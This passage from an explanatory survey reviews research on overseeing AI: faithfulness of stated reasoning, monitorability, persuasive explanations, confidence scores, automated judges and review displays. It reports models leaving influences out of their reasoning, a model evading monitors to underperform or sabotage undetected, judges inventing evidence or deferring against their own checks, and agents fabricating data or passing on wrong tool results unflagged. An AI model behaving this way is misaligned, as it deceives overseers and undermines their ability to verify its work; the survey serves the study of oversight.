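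Even imperfectly faithful reasoning can be useful evidence. In Young's data, the five kinds of hint in the table changed the answer in about 34% of runs. If a hint is credited in the reasoning only when it changed the answer, then the probability that an uncredited hint changed the answer is 14% rather than 34%. That should somewhat reassure a reader, as long as the hints and models resemble those in the test.

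A model's stated reasoning may leave out information that influenced its answer. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An agent that copies an old review from the repository may therefore be less likely to mention it in its reasoning when the review leads to the right verdict than when it leads to a wrong one. An overseer would want to know in both cases, since the agent may have no old review to copy next time.

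An overseer may also see only the final answer, and so can miss evidence in the reasoning. Using a simple keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment. A more innocent explanation is that a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains.

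### When the answer depends on the reasoning

One explanation for unfaithful reasoning is that the model had already settled on an answer and the text merely justifies it. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a study of models' internal activity called *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that models can settle on an answer early and keep producing reasoning for show. This suggests that reasoning might be more trustworthy on hard problems, where the model can't reach the answer without it. Emmons and colleagues argued for this view in 2025 and found that overseers could detect almost everything they were looking for when the reasoning was necessary.

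*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports exceptions. The researchers gave models difficult classification problems, such as diagnosing thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient. To measure one fact's influence, they removed the sentence containing it and compared the answers over at least a thousand runs.

Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis in 50 of 100 runs when the record includes the patient's sex, and in 40 of 100 when it doesn't. At least 10 of the 50 right answers, or 20%, then depended on the patient's sex. In general, if *p* is the success rate with the fact and *p*₀ the rate without it:

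minimum share of right answers that depended on the fact = (*p* − *p*₀)/*p*

If the reasoning uses the patient's sex in only 5 of the 50 right answers, or 10%, it accounts for at most half of the known influence. The monitorability score would be 10% divided by 20%, or 0.5. The calculation applies to a large set of answers and can't identify which ones the fact influenced.

The researchers counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model gave the right diagnosis less than 1% of the time when made to answer immediately. In Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the right answers that met this condition, and a record field about the drug thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never used either fact, so both scores were close to zero. It sometimes began by listing the patient's details, but the researchers counted a fact as acknowledged only if the model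 then reasoned with it.

They also tested whether the model reasoned without the omitted fact and used it only when choosing its answer. They took reasoning produced without the fact and inserted the fact at the point where the model had settled on a diagnosis. This produced only 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field, so most of the influence seems to have worked through the reasoning itself, although nobody reading the text would have seen it.

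The largest model in these experiments had 31 billion parameters, and the omitted facts were harmless. Bürger and colleagues also note that a model could earn a perfect score by listing every fact as influential, which wouldn't show a reader which facts mattered. Their results are compatible with those of Emmons and colleagues if an influence is more visible when the model has to do more work with it. Bürger and colleagues expect, but have not shown, that an influence requiring many consecutive steps will appear in the text. If so, the release manager is more likely to spot an elaborate plan to cheat in an agent's reasoning than to notice that a reassuring comment made the agent less careful.

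### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Developers read chains of thought, usually with another model's help, to catch misbehaviour. The reasoning does not have to be completely faithful for this to work. Researchers call it monitorable if a reader can use it to accurately predict a particular property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a test. According to Bürger and colleagues, Baker and colleagues showed in 2025 that such monitoring was highly reliable at catching leading models cheating on coding tasks.

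The method has since become less reliable for at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When instructed to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests undetected and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI called the decrease in monitorability "substantial" in the model's system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

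OpenAI emphasises that these findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade its monitors. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. Astra's reasoning could therefore be less incriminating partly because it behaves better. But better behaviour doesn't explain the tests in which Astra misbehaved as instructed and the monitors missed it.

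The decline matters because clean reasoning is strong evidence of good conduct only if misconduct usually leaves a trace in the reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good runs never raise an alarm and 90% of bad runs do. Clean reasoning is then 10 times as likely in a good run as in a bad one. If only half of bad runs raise an alarm, it is only twice as likely, even though the text may look the same. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

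Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts objected to Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that runs text through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation between written words. They feared that other companies would adopt the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. They did not necessarily blame the design for Astra's lower monitorability.

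### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An explanation can help an overseer without describing how the model reached its answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) defined an explanation as supporting detail for why an answer is correct, and tested whether such detail helps people make better decisions.

Researchers gave 308 US adults eight factual yes-or-no questions each, with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves and never revealed whether an answer was right.

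The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, giving it the right answer for one version and the wrong answer for the other. Participants therefore read competent justifications of both right and wrong answers.

| What Theta provided | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
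| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Participants rated justifications for wrong answers about as highly as those for right answers (5.51 against 5.52 out of 7 when there were no sources). They wanted to ask a follow-up question about 65% of wrong answers given without an explanation or sources, compared with 28% of those given with an explanation.

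Sources increased participants' agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, but participants opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they had one. The researchers had checked that the links were real and mostly accurate, so the experiment doesn't show how participants would respond to irrelevant or invented sources.

In the first row of the table, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what participants already believed. Some of the agreement probably had little to do with Theta.

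The best format also depends on how often the system is right. Theta was right half the time. If people agreed at the same rates with a system that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would be 63% with the answer alone, 69% with sources, 72% with an explanation and 74% with both. Explanations alone would then beat sources alone, because right answers would far outnumber wrong ones. But all four figures are well below the 90% they would reach by always accepting the system's answer.

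Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, so a reader could find the error with one division. People relied less on wrong answers with such contradictions than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or none. This is weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment, because there were only three contradictions and the researchers did not assign them at random. It does suggest that people can use an explanation to catch an error when the error is visible in it.

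In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how people detect AI errors, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. They add that most studies measure whether people relied on an answer, not whether they doubted it or tried to check it. This matters here because the click rate was low, and some participants may have become more cautious on seeing links they never opened.

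### Longer explanations and training on approval

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the probability that the answer was right. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

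The comparison uses AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People reading the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations did not convey most of what the internal confidence could distinguish about right and wrong answers.

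In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations while keeping the answers the same. For one of the three models, the median length was 115 words for long explanations, 34 for short ones and 9 for a bare statement of the answer and the model's stated confidence. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC on this measure was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

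Participants in these experiments had little other evidence to judge by. Most lacked specialist knowledge of the multiple-choice questions, and the researchers told those judging short answers not to look anything up. In the multiple-choice tasks, where participants also gave their own answers, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. An expert might learn more from a long explanation in her own field.

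Wording had a stronger effect than length. People trusted an answer less when it began "I am not sure" and more when it began "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate. This analysis reused existing responses, so it only simulated what honest wording could achieve if a developer supplied it.

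Models may produce persuasive text partly because developers train them on human approval. In the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, described earlier, evaluators accepted 41% of the model's wrong answers about long passages before such training and 65% afterwards. The training therefore made their approval a poorer guide to correctness. Even if they had accepted every right answer, they would have been only 2.4 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one before training, and 1.5 times as likely afterwards.

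The later results are consistent with that experiment but do not replicate it. They show that justifications can persuade people without helping them judge. Kim and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences helps explain why models produce detailed justifications by default, but neither they nor Steyvers and colleagues compared a model before and after such training, so their findings do not show how much of this effect comes from training.

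### Confidence scores

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how 184 people responded to an AI system's stated confidence while solving 20 logic puzzles. For each puzzle, participants chose one of five answers, then saw advice from a simulated AI system that was "highly", "moderately" or "slightly" confident, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on ten of the 20 puzzles.

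The researchers called the system's confidence calibrated in eight puzzles, where it was either right and highly confident or wrong and only slightly confident. They called it miscalibrated in seven, where it was either right and only slightly confident or wrong and highly confident. In the other five, the system was moderately confident. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after calibrated advice and by 2 points after miscalibrated advice.

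This is an unusual use of "calibrated". A system that is right on 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but still wrong on one in five of them. Calibration describes a whole set of answers, so a single confident mistake doesn't disprove it. Fregosi and colleagues in effect compared scores that guided people correctly with scores that misled them. If people pay any attention to scores, the first kind should help more.

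The experiment is more informative about how much attention people paid to the confidence scores. Of the 15 high or low scores, eight pointed the right way and seven the wrong way, which is barely better than chance, but people still followed them. When people who had started with a wrong answer received correct advice, they switched more often than not if the advice came with high confidence, but kept their answer more often than not if it came with low confidence.

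Confident wrong advice had less influence. Participants who had started with the right answer abandoned it more often when the wrong advice came with high confidence, but most still kept it. They had solved the puzzle themselves, so they could weigh the confidence score against their own answer. The release manager has not reviewed the files and so has no judgment of their own to weigh against the score.

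The researchers acknowledge that differences in puzzle difficulty may also have contributed to the gap between 20 points and 2, because all participants saw the same puzzles in the same order. They also suggest that participants sensed when confidence was miscalibrated, because participants rated that advice less useful (2.09 against 2.21 on a four-point scale). The difference is small, and participants may instead have recognised some of the wrong answers.

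An overseer can learn very little from a model's confidence score unless someone has compared such scores with results. Answers marked "90% sure" might be right 90% of the time, 60% of the time, or no more often than answers marked "50% sure". The score may not come from the model's internal probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues cite research in which asking a model to state its confidence gave less accurate results than reading those probabilities directly.

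Using an AI system for longer isn't enough to teach an overseer how far to trust it if she never sees the results. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people 15 skin lesions each. Each lesion came with an AI system's melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it. The participants did not see the true diagnoses. The researchers had expected participants' trust to match the system's performance more closely as they gained experience, but found no evidence that it did.

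Confidence scores can also be perfectly calibrated and still useless for deciding what to check. Suppose an agent's reviews are right 80% of the time and it reports 80% confidence in every one. The manager learns the average accuracy but can't tell which reviews are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a second agent reports 99% confidence in reviews that are right 90% of the time and 95% in reviews that are right 50% of the time. Both figures are too high, but once the manager knows the pattern, she can check the "95%" reviews first.

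To find such a pattern, she needs to compare the scores with checked results, as she would with a vendor's stated accuracy. She should check a random sample of reviews at each confidence level, because checking only the low-confidence ones would miss the high-confidence mistakes.

### Reasoning that can be checked step by step

Defenders of stated reasoning can reply that most of these experiments gave people text to read but few ways to test it. A person who can check each step doesn't need to trust the explanation or know whether it is faithful. Fok and Weld's maze is the simplest example. In an experiment of this type, included in Blanchard and colleagues' review, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people simulated AI advice on mazes and found that explanations can reduce overreliance (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*).

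| Experiment | What people received | What they could check |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Explanations, sources or both | The linked pages and any contradictions in the text, but no searches of their own |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Explanations of varying length | The text against their own knowledge |
| Wen and colleagues | Answers about a passage, or programs | The passage or the program's behaviour, within a time limit |
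| Fregosi and colleagues | An answer and a confidence score, without reasoning | The answer against the puzzle |
| Ventura and colleagues | Scores and a map of influential areas | The image, but not the diagnosis |

None of these experiments gave people a series of steps to confirm or reject one by one. Kim and colleagues' came closest, and participants did better with the features that gave them something to check. The reply is therefore plausible, and the experiments neither refute it nor test it properly. But in Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators who had material to check and a few minutes to check it were still misled by more persuasive wrong answers.

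Research on training gives the reply some indirect support. According to Young, Lightman and colleagues found that feedback on each step of a mathematical argument worked better than feedback on the final answer alone. Evidently, people or systems able to judge the steps can find errors in reasoning by examining them. Young also describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a computer program and the program calculates the answer, so the steps actually produce the answer. An overseer still has to check that the translation is right, and the method doesn't work for open-ended questions that nobody can express as a program.

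For the payments review, the manager could ask the agent to support each conclusion with a file, a line number and a short statement of what the line does. She could then compare the statement with the line in the original file. Such a comparison would have exposed the planted proof error in Smyth and colleagues' test. This method makes a reported fault quick to confirm, but it helps much less with a report of "no serious problems".

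## Experiments on automated judges

Comparing an agent's statements with the files they describe takes time, and a company that runs thousands of agent sessions can't have people check them all. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) add in *Grounded but Not Immune* that the session records are long and often take specialist knowledge to follow. Overseers therefore leave much of the grading to automated judges, language models that grade other AI systems' work. OverclaimBench used one to label reports, and the detector of unfaithful reports is another. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers also use judges' verdicts to compare models, select training data and reward models during training.

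The simplest judge reads only a fixed set of text, such as the task and the agent's answer, and returns a verdict. If an agent reports that it reviewed 40 files, this judge can assess whether the report is clear and consistent, but it can't check how many files the agent opened. A judge with tools can open the execution record, run tests and inspect the files. The judge in *WeaveBench* (2026), a set of long computer tasks, opens each file the agent delivered and reviews the agent's steps. A co-author also spot-checked its verdicts against the record.

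Even a judge with access to the record can miss what a simple program would catch. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two automated graders with human verdicts on 120 desktop tasks. A language-model judge agreed with the humans on 95 tasks, and a program written to check the state of each application agreed on 113. Some mistakes are nearly invisible on a screen, such as typing two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells. But the program can only check conditions that somebody thought to write down, so it can't replace a judge on open-ended work.

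### Labels on identical answers

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested whether text-only judges respond to labels that have nothing to do with the content. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, choosing the better text in each pair and giving a brief reason. The researchers attached a label to each text, such as "human expert" or "unknown source", then swapped the labels and asked again.

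GPT-4o was the only judge tested with the expert label, and only on the factual questions. It chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer was labelled as an expert's and the second as from an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. Across both arrangements, it chose the expert-labelled answer 59% of the time, whereas a judge that ignored the labels would have chosen it half the time. Date labels had a larger effect, shifting choices by 30 points in favour of answers labelled 2025 over those labelled 1950.

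The judges never mentioned a label in their written reasons, citing qualities such as clarity and completeness instead. Models in the planted-hint experiments likewise often left the hint out of their reasons.

A follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six judges and more kinds of label. It reports the same 18-point expert effect for GPT-4o, so the expert result still comes from only one model and 100 pairs. The effects of the other labels varied widely in size. For the stories, the table shows how many percentage points the judge's rate of choosing the first story changed when the researchers swapped the labels.

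| Judge | "Human" over "language model" | "Educated" over "uneducated" author | Reasons mentioning education |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 19 | 3.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25 | 74 | 13.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 46 | 5.5% |

Swapping the education labels reversed at least 74 of 100 verdicts by Qwen3-235B. Labels for the author's gender had little effect on any judge. The smaller shifts are less reliable, because a seven-point shift may come from as few as seven pairs.

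The judges rarely mentioned the labels in their reasons, but on the factual questions Qwen3-235B mentioned the education label in 76% of its reasons and Gemma 3 did so in 58%. A mention doesn't prove influence either. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on those questions, although swapping that label moved its choices by only three points. As with the planted hints, removing a label and rerunning the judge shows whether the label affected the verdict.

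The people in the AI nurse experiment also favoured the human source. But they rated one source on a scale, while the judges chose between two texts, so the effect sizes aren't comparable.

### Citations and endorsements

Citations can also lend authority to a text. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) introduce AuthorityBench, a set of true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine. They presented the claims to seven language models with a real citation, an invented one or none. The models responded to the claims rather than grading work, and another model assessed whether their responses were factually wrong.

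Invented citations raised all seven models' error rates on true claims by 3 to 22 percentage points. GPT 5.4 mini's error rate, for example, rose from 17.6% to 37.3%. Real citations also raised error rates on true claims in six of the seven models, though the citations used for general knowledge claims came from other subjects and did not match the claims.

Simple deference doesn't explain this result, which Khurana and colleagues describe as a failure of reasoning under authority pressure. A model that deferred to citations would make fewer errors on true claims that had one, because it would accept them more readily. In Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, invented citations increased errors on true claims and reduced them on false ones, which suggests that these models became more likely to reject any claim with a citation. Two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on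 both, which neither accepting nor rejecting cited claims more often would explain. The prestige of the cited journal had no consistent effect.

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 models on multiple-choice questions and found that a person's rank affected how much their opinion swayed the models' answers. One model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, answered 54.3% of a set of medical questions correctly on its own. Its accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points when the researchers told it that a first-year medical student favoured a wrong answer, and by 35.6 points when they attributed the same opinion to a board-certified physician. When the physician favoured the right answer, accuracy rose by 38.1 points.

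A model can reasonably give a physician's opinion more weight than a student's, especially if it can't look anything up. Based on these figures, physicians' opinions would improve the model's accuracy if more than about 48% of them were right.

### A false note to judges with tools

Brown and colleagues tested whether access to the evidence protects a judge from being misled by a false note about an agent's work. The judges were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each received the agent's full record and tools for examining the result, and all were told to investigate before giving a verdict.

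The judges assessed about 980 runs from five datasets, covering databases, file organisation, web research, command-line tasks and software repairs. Separate programs determined whether each agent had succeeded. A judge first assessed each run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this, adding a note that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently concluded that it was incomplete, if the judge had passed it, or complete, if the judge had failed it.

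| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy if every note is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 50.5% |

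The paper's headline figure, up to 40% of correct verdicts overturned, matches the average for Opus 4.7 when each dataset counts equally. Individual results ranged from 3% for Sonnet 4.6 on software repairs to 77% for Qwen3-235B on the database tasks, a rate based on only 47 verdicts. Taking the majority of three runs reduces but doesn't eliminate chance variation, so the smallest rates may partly reflect verdicts that would have changed anyway.

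Brown and colleagues suggest that judges may be harder to sway when the work comes with tests they can run, as in software repairs. The results for Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B fit this suggestion, but Opus 4.7 and GPT-OSS-120B abandoned more than a third of their correct verdicts on those tasks. Sonnet 4.6 had produced the repairs it was grading, so it may have favoured its own work.

All four judges changed wrong verdicts more readily than correct ones, so the evidence still influenced them. Whether such notes help depends on how often they are right. If a note that agrees with the judge leaves its verdict unchanged, Opus 4.7 would reach about 92% accuracy with notes that were always right and 47% with notes that were always wrong. To match its accuracy without notes, it would need notes that were right about two-thirds of the time. Sonnet 4.6 would need notes that were right only about half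 the time, but notes that were always right would raise its accuracy only to 83%.

Notes that falsely reported failure generally overturned more correct verdicts than notes that falsely reported success. In the file tasks, false reports of failure overturned 50% of correct verdicts, compared with 18% for false reports of success. The pattern held in four datasets but reversed in software repairs, where the rates were 21% for failure and 36% for success. Failing good work wastes the release manager's time, while passing bad work may let a defect reach customers.

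### Verifying correctly and then deferring

Brown and colleagues sorted the overturned verdicts into three types by comparing each judge's investigation with and without the note.

- **Over-trust:** the judge investigated much as before, reached the right conclusion and then reversed it to match the note. In one case an agent had moved 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there, then failed the run, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."
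- **Hallucination:** the judge invented evidence or a requirement to justify the new verdict. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, then failed the work because the agent had supposedly used the wrong folder. The judge's own check had shown that it was the right one.
- **Under-investigation:** the judge searched less thoroughly and stopped at the first sign that the note was right. One task required an analysis of about 300,000 employees, but the agent had made up a table of 12. Without the note, the judge counted the real records and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. After a note of success, it never counted them and gave the work 95.

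Over-trust accounted for 67% of the harmful reversals by Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of those by Opus. (The paper's tables list Opus 4.7, but two passages about this analysis name Opus 4.6.) The two open-weight judges had a more even mix of failures.

A panel of three language models, itself a kind of automated judge, produced these shares. To check the panel, three people independently classified 97 reversals. By majority, they labelled 73% over-trust, 18% under-investigation and 9% hallucination. The panel agreed with them in 74% of cases but labelled 26 reversals as hallucination, compared with their nine. The human labels therefore support the finding that over-trust was the most common failure, but the panel's exact percentages are less certain.

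For the two Claude judges, verdicts were somewhat more likely to flip in runs where the judge took more steps, though the correlations were weak (0.21 and 0.23). Brown and colleagues conclude that telling these judges to look harder would not solve the problem. But the researchers did not control how many steps a judge took, and ambiguous cases may both require more steps and leave more room for doubt. The examples of over-trust are better evidence for this conclusion, because in those cases the judge already had the facts it needed.

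Agents can make a similar mistake when doing the work themselves. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered the results that tools returned to 14 models. On arithmetic problems the models could solve without a tool, they gave the tool's wrong answer 33.5% of the time on average. In some cases a model's reasoning included doubts about the result and even the right answer, but the model reported the wrong one to the user without a warning.

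### What made the notes more or less harmful

Using Sonnet 4.6, Brown and colleagues varied the note and counted how many more types of error the judge reported in failed runs. When the note asserted that the errors were present, the judge reported 46% to 65% of the types it had not reported before, compared with 22% to 24% when the note asked it to check for them. Attributing the note to a human expert had a larger effect than attributing it to an earlier automated judge, and confident wording had a larger effect than hedged wording.

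This test measured changes in what the judge reported, but did not establish which of the additional errors were real. It still suggests that an overseer who wants to pass on a concern should ask the judge to check it instead of presenting it as a finding. Hedging alone may not be enough, since in a separate test, the four judges reversed about 8% of their correct verdicts after a tentative remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work.

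The researchers also tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-sentence instruction not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass to audit verdicts of failure | 16% | 29% |

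Brown and colleagues stress that the remedies preventing the most harm also removed many useful corrections. About a third of the corrections across the four judges came from better investigation. In one case, the note prompted a judge to find an archived copy of a blocked web page, which showed that the agent's claim was false.

The one-sentence instruction still looks worthwhile, because the judge's correct verdicts outnumber its wrong ones by about three to one. In 100 runs with an opposing note, Sonnet 4.6 would lose about 13 or 14 correct verdicts and fix seven or eight wrong ones without the instruction, but lose about four and fix about three with it. The researchers wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it may work less well against other misleading context.

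### Reading only the verdict

Suppose the release manager has an automated judge check the agent's review, and the judge's instructions mention that a security specialist has already approved it. If she sees only the judge's verdict of "pass", she can't tell whether the judge based it on the files or on the specialist's approval. If she then treats the specialist and the judge as two independent opinions, she may be counting the same opinion twice.

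She would learn more from the judge's findings. In the database case, she would have seen 200 confirmed records beside a verdict of failure. The findings would help less in the employee case, where she would have to notice that the judge never counted the real records. A confidence score wouldn't reliably warn her. The judge's confidence fell from 0.99 to 0.70 when it wrongly failed the database work, but in a web-research task it rose from 0.82 for the right verdict to 0.92 for the wrong one.

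Brown and colleagues did not give human reviewers the same runs and notes, so their results don't show whether a person would have resisted the notes better. But the manager can repeat their comparison on her own work by rerunning the judge without showing it the specialist's approval and examining the evidence herself wherever the verdict changes.

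## Ways of presenting AI work for review

People who check an agent's work rarely have time to follow everything it did. What they notice depends partly on whether the software shows them every action, a summary, the original sources or a list of claims. Researchers have compared these displays and tried to change how people use them.

### Three studies of a computer-use agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser, runs code and works with files. The agent's usual display lists the planned steps, describes each action and shows screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

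In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs at once and could step in at any time. One job was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price and estimated one. Three of those six participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. In another job, a participant read that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held two.

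Participants found the display long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter displays on finished jobs. Eight of its 12 participants had also taken part in the first study.

| Display | Correct judgments when the agent was wrong | Correct judgments when the agent was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's actions | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Written summary with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
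| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The checklist looks best, but the first column is based on only 23 judgments per display. Each display also came with different jobs, so some of the differences may reflect how hard the errors were to find.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist. A green tick marked each requirement the agent had met, a yellow question mark meant the answer was unknown, and a red cross meant the agent had found contrary information. Clicking an item took the reader to the relevant action or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished jobs, four with the new display and four with the old one. Half the agent's answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per job.

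The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. It includes a small correction for small samples. Participants who caught an error took 271 seconds on average with the old display and 230 with the new one, and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds:

(230 − 271)/62 ≈ −0.66, or −0.65 with unrounded figures and the correction

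By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Old display | New display | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time, all judgments | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence, when participants missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

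The intervals show the range of true effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. They are wide because the study was small, and only the interval for confidence excludes zero, though barely. The time saving could be due to chance, or to participants catching easier errors with the new display.

The accuracy result is worse than it looks. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with both the old display and the new one. Overall accuracy improved slightly only because participants rejected fewer right answers, having rejected two with the old display. They were also more confident when they missed errors with the new display.

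Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks raised participants' confidence, although they did not test a version without them. The ticks looked like the results of checks, but the researchers prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. Participants' access to the web may also have narrowed the difference in accuracy, because many did the job themselves.

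### Why a reasonable process misled reviewers

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had gone about the job sensibly. One wrote that the overall process "looks quite reasonable", and another trusted the answer because the steps seemed logical. Participants caught the fewest errors with the flowchart, which displayed the process most prominently.

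The aquarium job suggests why. A sensible process is to find the ticket prices on the aquarium's website, multiply them by the number of visits and compare the total with the price of the passes. An agent that made up the child's price could follow the same outline as one that found it. A summary that looks equally good whether the answer is right or wrong has a likelihood ratio of 1.

A summary of the process can still reveal that the agent skipped a step. In one task, the agent had to check whether a reviewer had a child. One participant saw that this check was missing from the summary and correctly rejected the answer. If the agent had done the check badly, the step would still have appeared in the summary.

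Hiding the process would create other problems. Some participants struggled to see how the items in the checklist fitted together. Participants consulted the full list of actions eight times with the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the written summary. They wanted an overview that let them go straight to the details.

Participants also valued information that a list of actions leaves out. Only two people in the first study noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, an assumption that affected the ticket price. Every step could be correct given that assumption. Several participants in the second study praised the checklist for stating assumptions, and one preferred it because it showed what the agent could not find. For the payments review, the equivalent would be a sentence explaining what the agent counted as a "serious" problem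 and a list of the files it did not open.

### Retrieved passages and model explanations

A display can show the reviewer part of the original source, or a model's explanation of why an AI system's answer is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared the two with 162 people in the United States. Each participant checked 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong.

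One group could consult the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant to the answer, and the last read an explanation by a language model. Overall accuracy was 85.7% with the full article, 83.1% with the retrieved paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation. These differences were not statistically significant. The average time for a correct judgment fell from 46 seconds with the full article to 33 with the paragraphs and 25 with the explanation.

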